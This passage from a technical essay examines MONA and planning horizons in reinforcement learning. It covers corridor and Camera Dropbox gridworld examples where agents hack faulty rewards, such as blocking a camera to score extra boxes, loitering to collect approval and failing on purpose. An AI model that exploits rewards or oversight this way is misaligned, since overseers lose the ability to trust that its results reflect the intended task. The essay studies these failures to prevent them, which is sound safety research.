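at each step, and the discount factor drops from γ to λγ. At λ = 0 this is the one-step objective of MONA, with the guess as approval. At λ = 1 the guess disappears and the agent faces the original problem. For values in between, the total is the same as if each plan had a random length: after every step it ends with probability 1 − λ, and the agent then collects the guess for the state it has reached. The average plan lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps. In the corridor, an agent trained this way leaves the overrated cell once its average plan is longer than 20 steps, the same threshold as before.

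Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss exactly into two parts. One part, the bias, comes from relying on the guess. The other, the regret, comes from failing to solve even the shortened problem. If the guess is within ε of V* after the best constant correction, the bias is at most

(1 − λγ)²·ε / (1 − γ)²,

which falls as λ rises. The formula gets the direction right, but its size is of little use. For a one-step learner with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 it allows a loss of 40, against 3.8 from the older result.

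In one example, an agent moves along a chain of ten cells with a small reward near the start on one side and a better return on the other, beyond a penalty. Its guess at the optimal value function, V*, is either the value function of a short-sighted policy that takes the small reward or that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting cell, but its values rise and fall in the same places as V*, and with them the agent finds the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 or lower. With the short-sighted policy's values, the agent still fails at λ = 0.5 and needs a longer horizon. An overseer's average error would not reveal this difference, so a designer should also check whether the overseer's scores rank states correctly along the routes that matter.

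A result from Cheng and colleagues also supports the asymmetry in the corridor. They bound the bias by two sums. The first adds up how far the guess falls below V* along the optimal route. The second adds up how far the guess exceeds what the agent could achieve, over the states the agent visits. The second sum is hard to control because the agent's learning determines where it goes. It disappears if the guess is pessimistic in the sense that, in every state, some action is predicted to return at least as much as the guess for that state. Underrating a place that the best route avoids then does no harm. An overseer who is unsure about an unfamiliar situation would do better to score it low, provided that it does not lie on the only good route.

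The regret is why designers do not simply choose the longest horizon. Rewards from many steps ahead are noisy and take a lot of experience to learn from. In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best setting was close to λ = 0.95 throughout training, and performance fell when λ went above 0.98. This drop did not come from exploiting a faulty reward. But shortening the horizon without useful guidance did not help either. Across the four tasks with learned guesses, a shorter-horizon agent whose guess was zero everywhere did no better than an agent with the usual horizon and the same head start.

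### Why errors in a learned model call for a shorter horizon

A well-known result appears to point the other way. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that less accurate information calls for a *shorter* horizon. Their agent plans with a model, an estimate of where each action leads, which it has built from limited experience. The problem comes with a discount factor γ_eval, and the agent may plan with a smaller one, γ. Their theorem limits the loss to

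R·(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n)),

where R is the largest reward, S and A count the states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. P counts the policies that could be optimal for some way the world might work, and δ is the chance that the limit fails.

The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it vanishes when γ equals γ_eval. The second term is the loss from relying on the model. It grows with γ, partly because P grows. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so only one policy can be optimal unless there are ties. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy could be optimal under some model, which gives the agent many ways to fit chance patterns in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the number of potentially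 optimal policies grows gradually, so the discount factor allows fine control over it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, all with γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 short runs. Performance was best at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose with more data. When the model is exact, the second term is zero, and a shorter planning horizon can only reduce performance. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines how large that loss can be.

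The two sets of results differ in where the error enters. In Jiang and colleagues' problem, the agent's model of each step may be wrong, so a longer plan relies on more wrong information. Rewards beyond the horizon are ignored, with no overseer's judgement in their place that could also be wrong. In M-step training with approval at the end, the steps inside the plan are real, but the overseer's judgement that follows them may be wrong. A longer plan therefore relies more on real steps, and any error in the judgement comes later and counts for less.

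*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on control with learned models, states a theorem that contains both errors. For a horizon of H steps, the loss is at most

(2 / (1 − γ^H))·[C(ε_m, H, γ) + ε_p/2 + γ^H·ξ].

Here ξ is the error in the estimate at the end of the plan, and γ^H shrinks it as the horizon grows. The model error, ε_m, enters separately through C, and ε_p is the loss from failing to find the best plan. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a similar bound to show that lookahead protects an agent against some errors in its value estimates. An agent should plan over a few steps if its model is poor and its overseer is good, and over many steps in the opposite case.

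Suppose that in the corridor example the overseer is exact but the agent's map wrongly shows a prize of 0.5 eight steps behind it. With a horizon of seven steps or fewer, no plan reaches the imaginary prize, and the agent walks to the goal. At M = 8 it turns around. M therefore has to stay below 8, but the overrated cell required M to exceed 20, so there may be no horizon that works when both errors are present.

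MONA trains agents on actual outcomes in the environment, so in the simplest case it needs no model of it. But the rewards inside the horizon can be wrong in another way. The agent may be rewarded for a second box that the designer never wanted, even though its information about that reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this problem from the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues study, because more data does not fix it. It affects the choice of horizon in a similar way, however. Each extra step that reduces the effect of the overseer's mistakes also lets the agent pursue more of the faulty reward, which sets an upper limit on M.

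## Estimating the longest horizon that avoids exploitation

A longer planning horizon M can include the payoff of a reward hack. It can also let small errors in approval add up until collecting approval is worth more to the agent than finishing the task. Each problem sets its own upper limit on M.

### How long a hack takes to pay off

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 1, losing 0.01 per step, and passes a side passage on the way. Three steps into the passage, a faulty counter gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The overseer doesn't know about the counter and gives approval once, at the end of each plan, based only on the agent's distance to the goal.

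At the mouth of the passage, an agent with M = 2 can't reach the payout within its planning horizon. Entering would only take it farther from the goal, so it walks past. With M = 3, the plan that ends at the counter scores 1.97 and walking past scores less than 1, so the agent enters. The longest safe horizon is one step shorter than the hack, counted from the first preparatory step to the payout.

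An agent with M = 2 ignores a payoff on the third step, however large, so it would still walk past the counter if the payoff were 200. A discount factor doesn't protect against large payoffs in this way. At γ = 0.5, a payoff on the third step keeps a quarter of its value, so 2 shrinks to 0.5 but 200 shrinks only to 50.

In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, agrees that this delay determines when hacking begins in their gridworld. He adds that hacking begins earlier from some states because the agent needs to look fewer steps ahead. A designer therefore has to count the delay from the closest point the agent reaches during normal work. If the agent starts three steps before the passage, the counter is six steps away, and a designer who counts from the start would think M = 5 was safe. But the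 ordinary route leads past the passage, where M = 3 is enough for the agent to hack.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms. An agent that looks M steps ahead can carry out a hack longer than M steps if the early steps happen to score well for other reasons. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because strategies that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by luck.

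Errors in approval make such accidents more likely. Suppose the overseer rates the first cell of the passage 0.05 too high. An agent with M = 2 now plans to step in and stand there, because the overrating exceeds the 0.03 this plan loses compared with walking on. One step later the counter is two steps away, so the agent heads for it. An agent with M = 1 also steps in, but the counter is still beyond its horizon, so it stands in the overrated cell forever. The error lowers the longest safe horizon from 2 to 1, and at 1 the agent no longer does its job.

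Lindner told Filan that he considers random error fairly harmless in this respect, since dangerous hacks tend to be subtle and random scores would rarely lead an agent into one. A bias that happened to favour the steps that prepare for a hack would be worse. He considers it an open question whether real overseers have such a bias, but he expects that they don't, because those steps usually look strange for the task.

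A designer can list the known hacks and count the steps in the shortest one, but an unknown hack may be shorter, so the count is only an upper bound on the safe horizon. The safe horizon also depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm in a single step, but they admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

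### What the theorem on control incentives rules out

The MONA theorem on control incentives gives this reasoning a formal basis for M = 1. Its proof uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it affects, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. By an earlier result on such diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward it is trained on. In ordinary RL, the agent is trained on every later reward, and the chain of states leads to all of them. In MONA, it is trained only on the present reward and approval, so no chain through a later state leads to either.

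This holds however large the later rewards are, and whether or not the overseer would recognize the hack. It assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states. If it did, there would be arrows from those states to the approval.

The theorem doesn't extend neatly to longer horizons. With M = 5, chains can run through the next five steps, so the agent can have an incentive to control anything along those chains. The result about diagrams also covers only a single decision, so it omits the indirect influence that rewards beyond the horizon have through the agent's later actions.

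Even at M = 1, training gives the model no incentive to prepare a hack but does not discourage it from preparing one. Filan pressed Lindner on this using the programming environment, where a model writes tests and then code. If trivial and thorough tests earn the same score on the first turn, training favors neither, and the outcome depends on which kind the model already tends to write. Lindner replied that a model would probably not start out writing trivial tests. He also suspected that the model rating the tests slightly preferred comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness.

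A short horizon is therefore safest when the agent loses some approval by preparing a hack. The overseer only has to score a step that looks pointless a little below one that looks useful, which doesn't require understanding the hack. If the difference is small, a small error can cancel it. In the corridor, a one-step agent loses only 0.02 by stepping into the passage.

### Horizons that are worse than shorter and longer ones

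Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that more foresight always earns more reward, in which an agent chooses once between two paths. In the interview, Lindner gives the rewards as +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower one. An agent with horizon M adds up the first M rewards on each path and takes the one with the higher total.

| Horizon M | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Full return |
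|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent chooses well by luck, because the first reward happens to point the same way as the last.

The example has no overseer, which is equivalent to having one who forecasts 0 for all rewards beyond the horizon. At M = 1, the remaining rewards are 90 on the upper path and −90 on the lower, so the forecasts are off by 180 in total. At M = 2, they are 100 and −100, so the total error is 200. The full returns differ by 182, so the agent chooses wrongly only when the total error exceeds 182. If an overseer's forecast were within 90 of the truth on each path, the agent would choose the upper path at every horizon.

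An agent that behaves well at one horizon may therefore behave badly at a shorter one. A designer who finds that M = 3 works and M = 4 leads to hacking still has to test M = 2 before relying on it. Lindner's team looked for a reasonable assumption that would exclude such cases, for example that a random policy rarely finds something that looks good early but ends badly. Filan suggested assuming that rewards change gradually, each one depending on the one before, so that a later reward is a better guide to the distant future than an earlier one. Lindner liked the idea but said his team had found no set of assumptions they were happy with.

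### When approval adds up around a loop

When approval counts at every step, the horizon can have an upper limit even without a faulty reward. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1, other steps earn nothing, and the overseer adds 0.05 to the score of every step except the one that ends the episode. The agent must choose between finishing the task at once and entering a loop from which it cannot get back to the goal within its horizon.

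Going round the loop earns 0.05·M. At M = 20 this equals the reward for finishing, and from M = 21 the agent prefers the loop. If the agent has a discount factor instead of a cutoff, looping forever is worth

0.05 / (1 − γ),

which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.95.

The limit of 20 steps applies only at a fork where idling rules out finishing later. If the agent can idle next to the goal and still finish afterwards, M = 2 is already too long, as it was for the box at the edge of the hole. Idling for one step and then finishing earns 1.05, compared with 1 for finishing now. The threshold for the discount factor stays at 0.95, because a step of delay earns 0.05 and reduces the value of finishing by 1 − γ. A discount factor therefore protects better than a strict cutoff against a small bonus on every step, but worse against a large payoff far in the future. In either case, a penalty for delay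 larger than the bonus removes the incentive to idle.

This upper limit doesn't arise when approval counts only once, at the end of the plan.

A harsh overseer creates the opposite problem. If the overseer subtracts 0.05 from the reward at every step except the last, an agent that counts the whole episode has an incentive to end it soon. Reaching a goal with a reward of 1 in eleven steps gives a total of 0.5 after ten deductions. Reaching it in thirty-one steps gives −0.5, so if the agent can end the episode immediately by failing, for a reward of 0, it fails on purpose. A short horizon doesn't help, because an agent whose horizon ends before the goal counts only the deductions. It also fails on purpose unless the overseer's approval of good moves outweighs them.

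Random errors that average zero can also create profitable loops if each move gets the same error every time, because the agent needs only one place where the errors are in its favour. A corridor of a hundred cells has 99 places where an agent can step forward and back again. Suppose the correct scores for these two moves cancel out, but each score has an independent fixed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error over the two moves then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and in the best of the 99 places it is usually about +0.18 per step, so six steps there are worth more than finishing.

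### What human trainers did

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this problem in agents trained by people and called it the positive circuits problem, after loops of behaviour whose total reward is positive. With γ = 1, repeating such a loop forever gives an infinite return, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, repeating a loop that averages 0.5 per step gives a return of about 50.

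People do tend to give more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone added up the rewards from 46 trainers in their own earlier experiments, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The total was positive for 45 of them and zero for the other. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

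Earlier researchers usually used short horizons without explaining why. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but most projects that used human reward set it between 0 and 0.9. One used γ = 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone's first test reused feedback from the 19 car trainers, who had taught agents that considered only the next reward. A program had used each trainer's key presses to build a model that predicted the reward for any action in any state. Knox and Stone trained new agents on these fixed models with fifteen discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 episodes each. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed under any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.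 Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and each repeated roughly the same circuit.

This test had a weakness, because the trainers had adapted to short-sighted agents and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. In the second test, people recruited online each trained one agent live, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent was a cartoon robot frog in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest path from the start to the water took 19 steps. One key gave a reward of 1 and another a punishment of −1, and pressing a key rapidly made its reward or punishment stronger. A session ended after five visits to the water or 300 steps.

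Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Judging from the significance levels that Knox and Stone report, all ten agents reached the water five times at γ = 0, as did seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at γ = 1. The groups were small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). An agent with γ = 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead on average, which is half the length of the route. The upper limit on the horizon in this task was therefore too low for planning toward the water to help much, and the trainers had to guide the agent step by step.

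Trainers adapted to higher values of γ by punishing more. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, whereas at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. The punishment was often not enough to prevent positive circuits, which appeared in 35 of the 42 reward models, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. Within each group, every agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that reached it.

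Knox and Stone concluded that an agent learning from human reward should be short-sighted when the task is to reach a goal that ends the episode. They considered making every reward negative, which would remove positive circuits and push the agent toward the exit, but this works only if every exit is a good one. A short-sighted agent can learn from the reward what to do in each situation but not what the goal is, so the trainer has to micromanage it.

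### Rewards as comments on actions

Positive circuits are less surprising if people don't intend their rewards to be added up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two accounts of what teachers expect: that a learner will try to maximize its total reward, or that it will take each reward as a comment on the action it has just performed. Participants trained virtual animals, giving feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and on a learner that changed over time in the other. Both experiments favoured the second account. The same four researchers state that conclusion in the title of a later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019).

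A trainer who gives +1 for each step toward the water and nothing for a step back is judging both moves sensibly. But a learner that maximizes the sum of its rewards can earn 1 every two steps by going back and forth. With a one-step horizon, the learner learns to walk to the water from the same feedback.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

An agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the reward, so an alternative to short-sighted training is to let the reward continue. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the agent reached the water, it went back to the start, and the rewards it earned from then on still counted toward the actions that had brought it to the water.

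In a task that never ends, an extra b on every step adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. The extra reward people give is not perfectly constant, but making the task endless worked well in the maze. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. The discount factor made no significant difference to success, apart from γ = 1, which suits endless tasks badly because every total becomes infinite.

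The far-sighted agents also seemed to learn both where the water was and how to get there. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from each of ten cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of these 19 agents still got there, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at the lower values. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could account for some of the difference in the first test.

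### Where the problem returned

These agents could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Practical learning methods mostly update the values of states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone tested such an agent in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, with plans of up to 40 steps from its current position. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every cell.

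Knox and Stone suspect that generous rewards were again the cause. All values start at zero, and mostly positive rewards raise the values of the cells that the agent updates. Familiar cells then look better than unvisited ones, so the agent stays near them and updates them again. It never gets close enough to the water for the trainer to reward it there. Starting all values at a rough estimate of the average reward might help, but they left that for later work.

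Letting the task continue made little difference to the overall success of these local learners, but it may have reduced relapses. Of the agents that had completed the route perfectly early in training, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the version with an end. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) brought these studies together and added a continuing version of the car task, using the 19 saved reward models and a learner with the same local bias. The continuing version did better than the original at every discount factor from 0.3 upward, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance still peaked at γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. They advised using short-sighted learning in current applications and treating far-sighted learning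 in continuing tasks as a research subject.

Another experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the episode, so a trainer who only punished would drive the agent into it. When the task continued, the best performers were again the far-sighted agents that updated every cell. When the task ended at the water or the pit, these agents did worse than the local learners, probably because they were better at finding positive circuits. The upper limit on the horizon thus depends on how thoroughly the agent optimizes. A horizon that is safe for a weak learner may be too long for a stronger one trained on the same approval.

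## Testing noise and horizon together in a gridworld

To see both limits in one experiment, a researcher needs an overseer with adjustable errors and a hack that takes several steps. Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in the MONA paper, provides both. Farquhar and colleagues adapted it from a toy model that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. They could vary the horizon in the gridworld from 1 step to 50, whereas their experiments with language models had only two steps per episode.

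### The board and the two rewards

Most of the experiments use a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner. The camera is just outside the grid, to the right of the bottom row, and points along that row toward the hole. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes boxes. An episode ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole, or after 50 steps.

Starting positions are random, except that no box may touch the edge and every box must be able to reach the hole. The two boxes therefore start somewhere in the four central cells, and there are fewer than a hundred possible starts. This is one of them:

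| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | | | | |
| Row 3 | | | agent | |
| Row 2 | | box B | box A | |
| Row 1 (bottom) | hole | | | |

The intended task takes five moves from here. The agent pushes box A down into the bottom row, walks around to its right side in two moves, and pushes it left twice. The camera detects the box dropping, and the episode ends.

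The hack takes eleven moves and begins with the same push, which puts box A between the camera and the hole. In the next four moves, the agent pushes box B left into the first column, moves above it and pushes it down into the hole. The camera doesn't see this, so the episode continues. The agent then walks round to the right of box A in four moves and pushes it into the hole with two more.

The agent receives what Farquhar and colleagues call the observed reward, which is 1 for every box, minus 0.01 per step. Their ideal reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one, with the same step penalty. The intended route earns 0.95 under both. The hack earns 1.89 under the observed reward and −0.11 under the ideal one. Fifty steps subtract only 0.5, so two boxes always earn more than one under the observed reward, however long the detour.

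### An overseer with a known error

To simulate approval, Farquhar and colleagues first computed an optimal policy for the ideal reward. This policy always sinks exactly one box. They then calculated the value of every position under it and used these values as the approval of a perfect overseer.

Suppose the agent in the example has just pushed box A into the bottom row. Stepping right, toward the far side of box A, leads to a position worth 0.97. Pushing box B left, the next move of the hack, leads to a position worth 0.95, because the agent would have to turn back to finish the job properly. A one-step agent therefore steps right, but the two values differ by only 0.02.

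The appendix on the gridworld does not specify which reward the value function uses. In the paper's theoretical results, approval is a value under the misspecified reward that the agent receives. Lindner told Filan that the gridworld also used this reward, applied to a policy that doesn't hack. The choice makes no difference here because the two rewards differ only for second and later boxes, and the policy never sinks a second box, even from a position where one has already gone in outside the camera's view. Sinking a second box would lose it 1, while waiting for time to run out would lose it at most 0.5.

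To make the overseer imperfect, Farquhar and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε to the values. The largest noise level they name is 0.9, which is 45 times the 0.02 difference between the two moves above. If the errors on the two positions are independent, an overseer this noisy ranks those moves in the wrong order 49% of the time, barely better than chance. It is still somewhat useful for avoiding disasters. If the agent pushes both boxes against the wrong walls, neither can ever reach the hole, and the position has a value of nearly −0.5. The noisy overseer would rate that position above a good one only about 13% of the time.

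### Planning exactly M steps ahead

The agent in these experiments does not learn by trial and error. It plans by value iteration, a method that works backwards through a complete table of the board. The planner starts by giving every position a value of 0 and then applies the update

V(s) ← max over actions of [reward + V(s′)],

where the reward includes approval and s′ is the position the action leads to. After one update, each number is the best score available in one step. After two, it is the best total over two steps, and after M updates it covers M steps. The agent then takes the move with the highest total. With M = 1 this is MONA, and with M = 50 it is value iteration over the whole episode.

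The planner has the rules, the rewards and every approval score, so poor exploration or too little training can't cause its failures. It also finds any exploit that fits within its horizon, which makes this a demanding safety test.

### What happened as noise and horizon changed

Farquhar and colleagues sorted the outcomes into three kinds: the agent fails to sink a box, behaves as intended, or blocks the camera and scores more than once. For each horizon, they plotted the share of starting positions that led to each outcome.

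With exact approval, the agent behaves as intended at M = 1. As the horizon grows, it begins to block the camera in episodes that start the fewest steps from the payoff, and at long horizons it does so consistently. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often fail at the task, and agents need a longer horizon to perform well as the noise increases. Even at high noise, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

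| Approval | Very short horizon | Intermediate horizon | Very long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour, then hacking from a growing share of starts | Hacking |
| Noisy | Frequent failure | Intended behaviour | Hacking |
| None | Failure | Solves the task once the reward is close enough | Hacking |

In the interview, Lindner estimated that planning horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps would work under noise, though he did not tie this range to one noise level. His point was that a designer would not have to choose one exact horizon.

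His explanation is that noise increases how far the agent has to look ahead to do better than the overseer, which raises the lower limit of the range. Noise has little effect on the delay before the hack yields reward, which sets the upper limit, so the range shrinks from below.

The example board gives similar numbers. Sinking one box takes five moves, so an agent with M = 5 can plan as far as a real reward and needs the overseer's opinion less. Sinking both takes eleven, so from this start the agent can plan the full hack at M = 11. These distances vary with the starting position, so the changes are gradual when Farquhar and colleagues count over all starts.

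Lindner said noise did much less harm than he had expected, although he thought one could probably have worked this out in theory. The result is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a mediocre overseer, but the width of the range of horizons depends on this board's layout. If the hack took six moves instead of eleven, there would be almost no room between it and the five moves the job needs.

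### Larger boards and harder hacks

Two further experiments changed those distances. In the first, Farquhar and colleagues enlarged the grid. The intended behaviour and the hack then took more steps, and both appeared only at longer horizons. The overall pattern stayed the same at each noise level.

In the second, Farquhar and colleagues made the hack harder without changing the job. They replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes depending on the setting, with each additional box adding steps. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be before it began to hack. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the length of the hack sets the upper limit on the horizon. Having four boxes also allows a worse outcome, because an agent that sinks all of them earns 4 under the observed reward and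 −2 under the ideal one, before step penalties. They tracked separately how often agents sank more than two.

They add that a designer working on a real task will not know how complicated the hack is, and so has to estimate the upper limit conservatively. The lower limit is easier to find, because it is usually obvious when an agent fails at its job.

### Why very noisy approval can be worse than none

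Farquhar and colleagues also removed approval by setting it to zero everywhere. As expected, the agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it was better at avoiding the hack than the agent with approval at ε = 0.9.

They consider this consistent with their view that a short horizon makes the agent safe and approval makes it competent. That view explains why an agent can be safe without approval, but not why noise would make it less safe. The example board suggests how noise could do so, assuming that approval counts only once, at the end of the plan.

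Suppose M = 5 and the agent has just pushed box A into the bottom row. It can sink box A in four moves in view of the camera, which earns 0.96 and ends the episode, so it receives no approval. It can instead sink box B behind box A in four moves and then make one more move, which earns 0.95 plus the approval for the position it reaches.

- An exact overseer values that position at −0.44, because the policy behind the scores has nothing left to gain and 44 steps to wait. The second plan totals 0.51, and the agent sinks box A.
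- Without approval, the second plan totals 0.95, and the agent still sinks box A.
- With noisy approval, the agent prefers the second plan if the overseer overrates the position by more than 0.45. At ε = 0.9, this happens about 31% of the time for any one position, and the agent can choose among several.

If the fifth move is a step to the right, box A is then five moves from dropping in, within the agent's horizon. An agent that looks five steps ahead can thus carry out a hack that takes eleven. The noise only has to make staying in the episode look attractive, not favour hacking in general, because blocking the camera is how the agent stays in the episode after scoring.

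Inactivity may also explain part of the difference. An agent with no approval or reward within reach makes no progress, so it rarely gets close to the hack. Similarly, Heath suggests that insufficient training may partly explain the absence of hacking under learned approval in his own pilot. Experimenters should therefore compare hacking rates only between agents that do the task about equally well.

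This comparison slightly qualifies Lindner's account. If only the length of the hack determined the upper limit, the limit would be the same under heavy noise as with no approval. The upper limit may barely change at moderate noise but still drop when the errors are as large as the reward for a box.

### Runs with a neural network

Value iteration needs a table of every position, which is impossible for most real tasks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error and limits how much each update can change its behaviour. These runs all used noise-free approval and compared only MONA with ordinary RL, so they provide no evidence about noise or the horizons in between.

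Averaged over ten runs each, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and PPO with MONA learned to sink one box. Heath took the final rates from the data that the original team released:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm the results of the original runs. Heath reran the value-iteration version from the released code, but his PPO runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The published PPO settings used a discount factor of 1, so ordinary RL gave later rewards full weight, and only the one-step cut-off limited the MONA agent's foresight.

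MONA could produce a contrast this strong either by removing the incentive to hack or merely by steering the agent's exploration so that it never discovers the hack. Lindner described such a steering effect to Filan, in which a MONA agent easily finds good first steps, training reinforces them, and the agent then explores from better positions. If steering were the only cause, an agent that already knew the hack would keep using it.

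To separate the two, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. They plotted the best of three runs and reported that the other two looked similar. Steering cannot explain this result, because the agent began with the behaviour it was supposed to avoid. The result depends on approval scoring the preparatory moves below the alternatives. With exact approval, a gap of 0.02 is enough. At ε = 0.9, the gap would often be reversed for a one-step agent, and the team did not test whether the agent would still unlearn the hack under those conditions.

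### How the noise and approval entered

Two details of the value-iteration experiments affect how far the results carry over to other settings. The first is whether the overseer's errors are fixed. The paper's description suggests that they are, with noise drawn once for each position, and the results support this reading. If the noise were redrawn at every judgement, the errors would average to zero for a planner that works with averages, and noise could not have raised the lower limit. A designer whose overseer makes errors that mostly change from one judgement to the next can therefore expect to do better, provided that the training averages over many judgements.

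The other detail, how often approval is added, is harder to settle. The gridworld appendix describes adding it at every step, but at horizons longer than one step, the behaviour that Farquhar and colleagues report better fits their general formula, which adds it once. If each move earned the value of the position it led to, an agent with exact approval would put off the final push, like the corridor agent that waited beside the hole. Over 50 steps it could collect more than 40 in approval by loitering, compared with less than 2 in reward for sinking both boxes. Agents with long horizons would then loiter, but in the published results they hack. Perhaps approval was added only once, or as the change in value at each step, which creates the same incentives.

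Adding it once leaves the results at high noise unexplained, however. By the corridor arithmetic, an agent leaves an overrated position only when M times the step penalty exceeds the overrating. At ε = 0.9, an agent can usually reach some position that the overseer overrates by 0.9 or more. The step penalties would take over 90 steps to outweigh that, which is longer than the episode. Such agents should therefore loiter at every horizon, yet Farquhar and colleagues report strong performance at some horizons.

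The time limit could resolve this. If the planner tracks the steps remaining, then near the end of the episode there is no later approval to collect, and the agent can gain only by sinking a box. An agent that plans five steps ahead would loiter until the last moment and then finish. Under the three outcome categories, this would count as intended behaviour, even though the agent took 50 steps to do a five-step job. The appendix leaves unclear whether the planner tracks the steps remaining.

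Because of this uncertainty, the range of 5 to 15 steps may not hold beyond the one board and implementation tested. The evidence is stronger that noise raises the shortest useful horizon and that the length of the hack largely determines the longest safe one.

### Random noise as a model of human error

Lindner considers random noise "pretty benign" and thinks that even approval based on a completely random policy would probably be safe. Filan objected that human mistakes have structure, unlike random noise added to correct judgements. A structured mistake can skew approval in the same direction in thousands of situations.

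Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be a bigger problem. He thinks a bias toward preparations for a hack is unlikely. If a bias merely makes the overseer's advice worse, he expects that a designer can overcome it by lengthening the horizon a bit. He also hopes that people will correct a bias once the agent's behaviour exposes it, and said that the disagreement might depend on this. An overseer who sees a better choice demonstrated and does not update would be a problem.

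The gridworld experiments do not test either expectation, because all their errors are independent of the state of the board. There are reasons to doubt both. In the corridor, a position overrated by 0.2 traps the agent until its horizon exceeds 20 steps. In Camera Dropbox, hacking sets in at a horizon of roughly 15 steps. With the same step penalty there, an agent would need a longer horizon than that to escape the trap, so a horizon long enough to escape would also allow hacking.

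In this gridworld, an overseer could also plausibly have a bias that favours the hack. Lindner's case relies partly on the idea that preparations for a hack look strange to an overseer. In the example, the first preparatory move looks normal because it also starts a shortest route for the intended job. A busy overseer might judge each position by how close the boxes are to the hole. Every push in the hack brings a box closer, so this overseer would approve of all of them. After the first push, they would score pushing box B left above walking round behind box A, which moves no box. The exact overseer ranks those two moves the other way round.

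Such an overseer would be easy to add to the released code. Heath lists correlated errors and longer horizons among the tests still to be done. His pilot, which also tried learned approval, covered only horizons of one and four steps.

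## Training language models on imperfect step-level approval

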